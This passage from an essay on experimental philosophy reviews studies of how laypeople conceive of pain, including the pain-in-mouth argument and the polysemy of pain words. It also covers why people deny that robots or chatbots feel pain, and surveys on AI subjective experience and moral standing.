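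Borg and colleagues used the 60-statement study to look for standing tendencies, or "pain priors", towards one way of thinking. Such tendencies could matter for treatment, because a patient who believes that all pain comes from damage may see little point in psychological therapy. After reversing the scores for the bodily statements, they found that most people's overall averages were close to the middle, with a handful above 4.5 and one or two below 3.5. They call these results preliminary.

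People also agreed with statements that seem to conflict. They agreed that a painkiller can mask the experience of pain while the pain itself still exists (5.52), but also that if a painkiller gets rid of the experience, the pain is gone (4.93). They leaned towards agreeing that more tissue damage always means more pain (4.51), but agreed strongly that two people with the same amount of damage may have different amounts of pain (5.90).

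This is what the polyeidic account predicts, but people also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Someone who mildly agreed with everything would also score near the middle once the bodily scores were reversed. The average response was above the midpoint for all 22 mental statements and for 29 of the 38 bodily ones. Borg and colleagues reply that people did reject several statements, all of them bodily. So people were not agreeing blindly, but the tendency to agree may still explain some of the apparent conflict.

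### A pain in the mouth

Philosophers have also argued about what people mean by a pain "in" a body part. Ned Block offered this example in 1983:

- There is a pain in my fingertip.
- My fingertip is in my mouth.
- So there is a pain in my mouth.

The conclusion sounds wrong. If a pain were in a fingertip in the way that a splinter is, it should follow.

Michael Tye compares the argument to one about desires. Someone who wants to be in City Hall need not want to be in the ghetto, even if City Hall is in the ghetto. Tye thinks "pain" works like "want" because a pain is a mental state that represents something. Paul Noordhof compares the argument to one about a shoe with a hole in it. Putting the shoe in a box doesn't put a hole in the box, because "a hole in my shoe" describes the state of the shoe.

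Reuter, Sienhold and Sytsma, in *Putting Pain in its Proper Place*, argue that the conclusion follows but is misleading, because someone who says there is a pain in her mouth suggests that something is wrong with her mouth. They gave 174 people versions of the argument about different things and asked them to rate their agreement with the conclusion from 1 to 7. The average was 2.43 for pain, 2.53 for tissue damage and 2.86 for inflammation, but 6.10 for a paper-clip on the fingertip. Tissue damage is plainly in the body, so people can reject such a conclusion without thinking that the thing it mentions is mental.

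In a second experiment, they used fourteen items, including a splinter, a broken bone and perfume. One group rated how misleading each conclusion was, and another rated how much they agreed with it. The more misleading the first group found a conclusion, the less the second group agreed with it. The ratings of how misleading the conclusions were accounted for about 90% of the variation in agreement between items.

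Reuter and colleagues then asked people whether, "technically speaking", there was a pain in the mouth, even if it might sound misleading to say so. Average agreement rose from 2.10 to 3.79, still just below the midpoint. For inflammation, a cut and tissue damage, agreement rose above the midpoint. So the misleading suggestion explains part of people's resistance, but perhaps not all.

In *The Intuitive Invalidity of the Pain-in-Mouth Argument*, Liu objects that a speaker can normally take back a mere suggestion. "I'm meeting a woman for dinner tonight" suggests that the woman is not the speaker's wife, but he can add that she is. Liu asked 121 people to rate how much sense various sentences made, from 1 (perfect sense) to 7 (no sense at all). The dinner sentence with this addition scored 1.43. A sentence that reported a pain in the speaker's mouth but denied that anything was wrong there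 scored 5.45. "There is a pain in my mouth, but my mouth doesn't hurt" scored 6.76, about the same as a sentence about a married bachelor.

Liu concludes that people take a pain in the mouth to imply that the mouth hurts. A sore finger in the mouth doesn't make the mouth hurt, so it doesn't follow that there is a pain in the mouth. This explanation is compatible with pains being either mental or bodily.

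Liu's result seems to conflict with the painkiller study, in which about two-thirds of people accepted that there was a pain in a hand that didn't hurt. But the sentence about the mouth is in the first person. People usually find out about their own pains by feeling them, so it would be strange to report one and then add that it doesn't hurt, even if unfelt pains are possible.

### One word with two meanings

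Liu thinks pain words are polysemous, meaning that they have several related senses. One sense describes the state of a person, and another the state of a body part. "Tom expired and so did his student card" sounds like a joke because "expired" has to mean two things at once. In *Pain, paradox and polysemy*, Liu finds the same effect with "hurting", "aching" and "sore". On a scale where 7 is definitely odd, sentences like "Harry and my fingers are hurting" averaged 6.03, while sentences that joined two people or two body parts averaged 2.75.

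Any such sentence might sound odd just because it mentions a person and a body part together. In *The Polysemy View of Pain*, Liu checked this with sentences like "Max is tattooed and so is Shaun's arm", which scored 3.80 for oddness, against 5.02 for similar sentences with pain words. So the mixture explains some of the oddness, but pain words seem to add more. Liu concedes that the noun "pain" doesn't fit the usual version of this test. The case that the noun has more than one meaning rests on the other pain words and on grammar, since a person can be "in pain" but a leg can't.

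This account fits the case of the twins well. "Zed has pain" would naturally describe Zed, and "a pain in the foot" describes the foot. The account is also consistent with Greg's case, if people mean that he had a pain in the bodily sense.

Liu thinks people have two concepts of pain, whereas Borg and colleagues think they have one. Liu finds it strange that people could share a concept and disagree so deeply about what it applies to. People don't use a single concept of sadness for both a sad woman and sad music, and they don't disagree about whether tomatoes or experiences are red. Salomons and colleagues say their results fit either account. They suggest that stable differences between individuals would favour a single concept with several strands, but the 60-statement study found only slight signs of such differences.

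Liu also looks for the two senses in other languages. German speakers say that a leg "tut weh" but that a person "hat Schmerzen". In Mandarin, *tòng* can describe either Kate or her leg, much like "hurting" in English.

Liu and Colin Klein argued that Mandarin has no equivalent of "a pain in my back", so puzzles about where pains are may come from the grammar of English. Nie disputes their account of Mandarin. If Liu and Klein are right, philosophers should be wary of concluding from English that people think of pains as things with a location. But Mandarin speakers can still say that a leg hurts, which would leave open whether pain is a state of the leg or of the person.

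### Reuter's later work

Most of these experiments are about someone else's pain in an imagined situation. Coninx, Willemsen and Reuter (2022), in *Pain Linguistics*, instead studied what people communicate when they report their own pain. They conclude that only a pluralistic view adequately captures how people talk about pain.

Coninx, Willemsen and Reuter (2022) name three linguistic tests in the subtitle of *An Experimental-Linguistic Study of the Folk Concept of Pain*: implication, projection and deniability. Linguists use tests like these to separate what a sentence means from what it merely suggests. They check what listeners infer from the sentence, whether listeners still infer it when the sentence becomes a question or a denial, and whether the speaker can deny what was inferred. For example, someone who says she has a pain in her knee might try to deny that she feels anything unpleasant,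 or that anything is wrong with the knee.

This view is a change for Reuter. In the paper on the pain-in-mouth argument, he wrote with Sienhold and Sytsma that their results suggest pain is "a state of the body, not of the mind". With Coninx and Willemsen, he rejects the idea that people have a single, bodily concept of pain, at least when they report their own pain. Yet on the University of Zurich's *Kevin Reuter* page, which is undated, he writes that laypeople "by and large" consider pains to be bodily states.

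He can hold both positions if the bodily way of thinking is the more common one. A defender of the standard view could also accept pluralism and say that the view was only ever about pain in the mental sense. But Aydede and Hill would then have to restrict their claim that common sense rules out unfelt pains to cases where people use "pain" in that sense.

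## Why people say that a robot does not feel pain

The surveys about pain grew out of a study about a robot. Sytsma and another philosopher, Edouard Machery, wanted to know whether laypeople sort mental states the way philosophers do. Philosophers group seeing red with feeling pain because both are phenomenally conscious. Someone who groups them this way and doubts that a simple robot is conscious should deny both that it sees red and that it feels pain.

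Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, wrote stories about Jimmy, a simple robot, and Timmy, a normal human. In one story, Jimmy or Timmy has to find the red box among boxes of different colours and put it in front of the door, and does so. In another, the red box gives him an electric shock, and he doesn't try to move it again. Participants answered "Did Jimmy see red?" or "Did Jimmy feel pain?", or the same question about Timmy, on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") through 4 ("not sure") to 7 ("clearly yes").

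Laypeople said that Jimmy saw red (5.15 on average) but did not feel pain (2.54). Philosophers tended to deny both. Reuter reports that their average for seeing red was 3.48, well below the laypeople's but not far from "not sure", so they can't all have been confident that Jimmy didn't see red.

Sytsma and Machery concluded that laypeople do not share the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness. This is a problem for philosophers who say that anyone can tell from their own experience that there are phenomenally conscious states. If the existence of these states were that obvious, laypeople should group seeing red with feeling pain.

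The result has held up well. Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, notes that a replication project in experimental philosophy chose the study as one of 40 to repeat, and that laypeople were again more willing than philosophers to say the robot saw red. Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, adds that giving Jimmy a face with changing expressions made no difference. Sytsma and Machery also gave people a hard-to-read printout of the story about seeing, to make them think more carefully, and most still said that Jimmy saw the colour.

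But Sytsma and Machery chose a picture of Jimmy that looks like Shakey, a robot from the 1960s, and Jimmy only moves boxes. Their participants had never talked to a chatbot that could describe its own feelings.

### Why metal might not hurt

Sytsma and Machery first suggested that laypeople do not attribute pleasant or unpleasant states to robots. Seeing red is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Two other results fit this suggestion. People denied that Jimmy felt anger, and they were less willing to say that a robot smelled vomit or bananas than that it smelled something neutral.

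In *Revisiting the Valence Account*, Sytsma (2013) gave up this explanation after finding new evidence against it, and proposed one based on the bodily view. On this account, people think that the redness is on the box, so Jimmy can see it. They think that a pain would have to be in Jimmy's arm, and they doubt that a metal arm can have one because they think only soft, fleshy body parts can.

Sytsma and Reuter describe how Sytsma tested this. In one story, a woman loses her hand in an accident and gets either a hard, metallic robotic hand or a soft, fleshy bioengineered one. People were significantly more likely to say she felt pain if the new hand was fleshy. In a parallel story, she loses her eyes, and people were just as willing to say she saw red with robotic eyes as with bioengineered ones.

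This is a better test than the story about Jimmy, because the woman has a human brain and nobody doubts that she is conscious. If people cared only about whether there was a mind to have the experience, the kind of hand should not have mattered.

However, people may assume that a metal hand has no nerves. Then no signal would reach the woman's brain, and someone who thinks that a pain is an experience would also say that she felt none. The result favours the bodily view only if participants believed that both hands sent her brain the same signals. If they knew this, and knew that she cried out in both cases, the mental view would predict the same answers for both hands, while the bodily view would still predict a difference.

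The story about the eyes doesn't settle the matter. People naturally assume that replacement eyes work, because eyes that sent nothing to the brain would be useless. They have less reason to assume that a replacement hand has feeling, since a hand can hold a cup without it.

The bodily explanation also doesn't account for people's denial that Jimmy was angry. Hardly anyone thinks that anger is in an arm, and Reuter says that laypeople, like experts, consider emotions to be mental states. So people must have had another reason for that denial, and the same reason might have been enough for them to deny that Jimmy felt pain.

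### Did people think that Jimmy really saw?

Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols suspected that participants said Jimmy "saw" red because they had no other way to say that it had registered the colour. Their own study used a green box and let people choose any number of statements from a list that included "Jimmy detected green" and "Jimmy identified the green box". Only 7 of 25 people chose "Jimmy saw green".

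But only 16 of 28 said that Timmy saw green, and only half said that he detected it, although Timmy is a normal human who had just picked out the green box. Something about the list of statements seems to have made people less willing to agree. When Sytsma repeated the study with a blue box and more participants, 42% said that Jimmy saw blue. He then changed "saw blue" to "saw the blue box", moved that statement to the top of the list, and finally removed the statement about detecting. The share rose with each change and ended clearly above half.

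Even so, by "see" these people may have meant only that Jimmy could tell the colours apart. McLaughlin and Rose (2018), in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, think that butterflies see colours in this sense, although they doubt that there is anything it is like to be a butterfly. Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, raises the related worry that questions about what a robot sees or feels may make sense only to people who already think that robots can have experiences.

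Sytsma (2018) replies in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* that Peressini's new data do not undermine the original conclusion. Wyrwa also questions the data, because Peressini told participants how to understand the word "experiencer" and so may have measured how people use a concept they had just learned.

In *No Problem*, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) replaced "see" with "experience" and asked "Did Jimmy experience red?" The average answer did not differ significantly from the average for "see". This is a strong reply only if laypeople mean by "experience" what philosophers mean by it, and Reuter cites Sytsma's own study of everyday conversation, carried out with Eugen Fischer, as convincing evidence that they do not.

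Wyrwa thinks that two mental states are too few to show whether laypeople have a concept of phenomenal consciousness. Researchers would have to ask about the whole range of states that philosophers count as conscious, including smells, emotions and mental images, and about some that philosophers don't. The choice of states may matter, since Reuter reports that people group dreaming and vivid imagining with states like pain more than they do seeing and hearing. Perhaps people think of colour as something out in the world until a question directs their attention to their own experience.

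So Sytsma and Machery's conclusion about consciousness is less secure than their data. But the dispute is about the word "see", and it doesn't affect their other finding, that people denied that the robot Jimmy felt pain.

### Other reasons to deny a robot pain

Fiala, Arico and Nichols call it a platitude of our culture that robots cannot feel pain or emotion. People could pick this up from science fiction and repeat it without having any view about where pains are. This would explain their answers about anger as well as pain. It doesn't explain their answers about the woman with the metal hand, since she isn't a robot, but they might be assuming that her hand has no nerves.

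Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan think that people consider what a robot is for. In two experiments, they found that people's willingness to say that a simple robot smelled something or felt an emotion depended on what they assumed it was for, not on whether the state was pleasant. Jimmy's job is to sort boxes by colour, which requires something like sight but not pain. People might answer differently about a robot built to protect itself from damage.

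McLaughlin and Rose asked whether the right behaviour would be enough for people to say that a robot feels pain. In their story, a company makes robot babies out of steel and silicon that nobody can tell from human babies by looking at or playing with them. A bee stings Jane, who is two weeks old, and Jane-R, her robot double. Participants rated how far they agreed that each felt a sensation of pain. They also answered questions about itches, warmth and pressure, and about koalas, praying mantises, Venus flytraps and their robot doubles.

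People were much more willing to say that the living things had these sensations. They were more willing to say it even of a Venus flytrap than of the robot baby, although the robot cries when pinched and the plant does not. In a second study, people who did well on a test of reflective thinking were generally even less willing to say that the robots felt anything.

So people think that it matters what a thing is made of, and Reuter finds some agreement on this among researchers. That fits the bodily view, but it also fits the view that pain is an experience, because people can think that only living bodies produce experiences. McLaughlin and Rose themselves, for example, treat the feeling of pain as a paradigm of conscious experience and think that a steel and silicon baby would feel nothing.

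Their question about warmth may help to separate the two explanations. When Jane-R lies in the sun, her steel body gets warm. People who deny that she feels this warmth can't think her body lacks it, so they must think she lacks the feeling. The gap between robots and living things was so large over the four sensations together that it probably holds for warmth too. This suggests that people are at least partly denying that robots can feel anything at all, and that they would deny this whatever they thought about the location of pain.

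### A metal robot, a robot with flesh, and a chatbot

On the standard view, "it feels no pain" can only mean that the machine is not having a certain kind of experience. On the bodily view, it could mean either that there is no pain in the machine's body to feel or that there is nobody there to feel pain.

Suppose someone drops a hammer on a metal robot's hand. A person who holds the bodily view may say that the robot feels no pain because metal can't have pains in it. She could still consistently believe that it sees the hammer, remembers the last blow and dreads the next one. On the standard view, pain is just one more experience, so it would be strange to be so sure that a robot with these other experiences felt no pain. Many people who deny that a robot feels pain also think that it has no experiences at all, but we can't tell this from their answer about pain.

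Now suppose the robot is covered in living skin and muscle, and someone burns its hand. The hand is now soft and fleshy, so on the bodily view there may well be a pain in it. If our speaker still says the robot feels no pain, she must mean that nobody is there to feel it, or that the robot's control system isn't connected to the burned tissue. She could accept that "there is a pain in the robot's hand, but the robot doesn't feel it", which a defender of the standard view would call a contradiction.

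Sytsma and Machery asked only whether Jimmy felt pain. Researchers could ask first whether there is a pain in the hand of the robot with living flesh, and then whether the robot feels it. If people who knew the flesh was alive said no to both, then soft tissue would not be enough for a pain to exist, and the bodily explanation of why people deny that Jimmy feels pain would be incomplete.

There is some reason to expect people to hesitate to attribute pain even to something with a human body. The physical duplicate in Sytsma and Snater's study has human flesh and a human brain. Yet Reuter reports that the average rating for the statement that it would feel pain when injured was only 4.25 on a seven-point scale. He takes such results as quite strong support for the idea that people think of the mind as something more than the body. But the duplicate would need nothing beyond its body to have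 a bodily pain.

On the bodily view, a pain is in a part of the body, such as a hand or a tooth. A chatbot has no body, so someone who holds this view can say that it has no pain without having an opinion about machine consciousness.

But the bodily view also allows for hallucinated pains. A man who has lost a leg may seem to feel a pain in his missing foot, and the experience is just as awful as if the foot were there. If a chatbot could be in a state like that, someone who holds the bodily view could truthfully say that it had no pain, while someone who holds the standard view would say that it was in agony. They could agree completely about what was happening in the chatbot and still answer a survey differently.

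If people think of pain in both ways, depending on the context, chatbots may well lead them to think of it as mental, because there is no wound to look at, only what the chatbot writes. People who focused mainly on Jimmy's metal arm might treat a chatbot's complaint as a question about its mind, but studies of Jimmy can't show whether they do.

### Asking people about AI

Most surveys about AI ask about experience in general. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences, in May 2024. They told participants that anything with subjective experience can experience the world "from a single point of view". Their definition included perceiving, such as seeing and hearing, and feeling, such as "the experience of pleasure and pain".

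Some participants estimated how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. The table gives the median answers.

| | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Already in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |

Others named the year by which they thought there would be a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that such systems would exist. The median year for a 50% chance was 2050 among both the public and the researchers. The median estimate of the chance that AI would never have subjective experience was 25% among the public and 10% among the researchers.

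The definition groups perceiving with feeling, but laypeople separated the two in Jimmy's case. Someone who thinks that an AI with a camera sees colours, but that nothing without flesh feels pain, may answer 90% if she is thinking of sight or 5% if she is thinking of pain. "The experience of pain" is also ambiguous for her in the same way as "feels pain". So we can't tell from the survey how many people think that an AI could suffer without a body. The survey is much more recent than the work on Jimmy, but AI systems have changed a good deal since May 2024.

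How people understand the question matters because they connect pain with moral standing, or whether a thing's interests count for their own sake. Bastian Jaeger and Maarten Bosten asked 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines about the mental capacities and moral standing of various entities (abstract reprinted in Kevin Lewis, *Getting Philosophical*, 2026). In all six countries, the moral standing people gave an entity was most strongly related to how much sentience (the capacity to feel pleasure and pain) they attributed to it. This is a correlation, so some people may instead attribute more feeling to things they already care about.

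Many who write about the ethics of robots also connect pain with moral status. Sharkey, a computer scientist, writes that robots would deserve moral status if someone showed that they could feel pain, and that it is unclear whether they would deserve moral concern if they couldn't.

This reasoning works on the standard view, where saying that a machine can't feel pain rules out a whole kind of suffering. But on the bodily view, a person may deny that a chatbot feels pain only because it has no body, and then wrongly conclude that nobody needs to worry about how people treat it, without considering whether it could be afraid or miserable, or could seem to itself to be in pain. Researchers who want to know whether people think an AI can suffer would do better to ask about those states separately.
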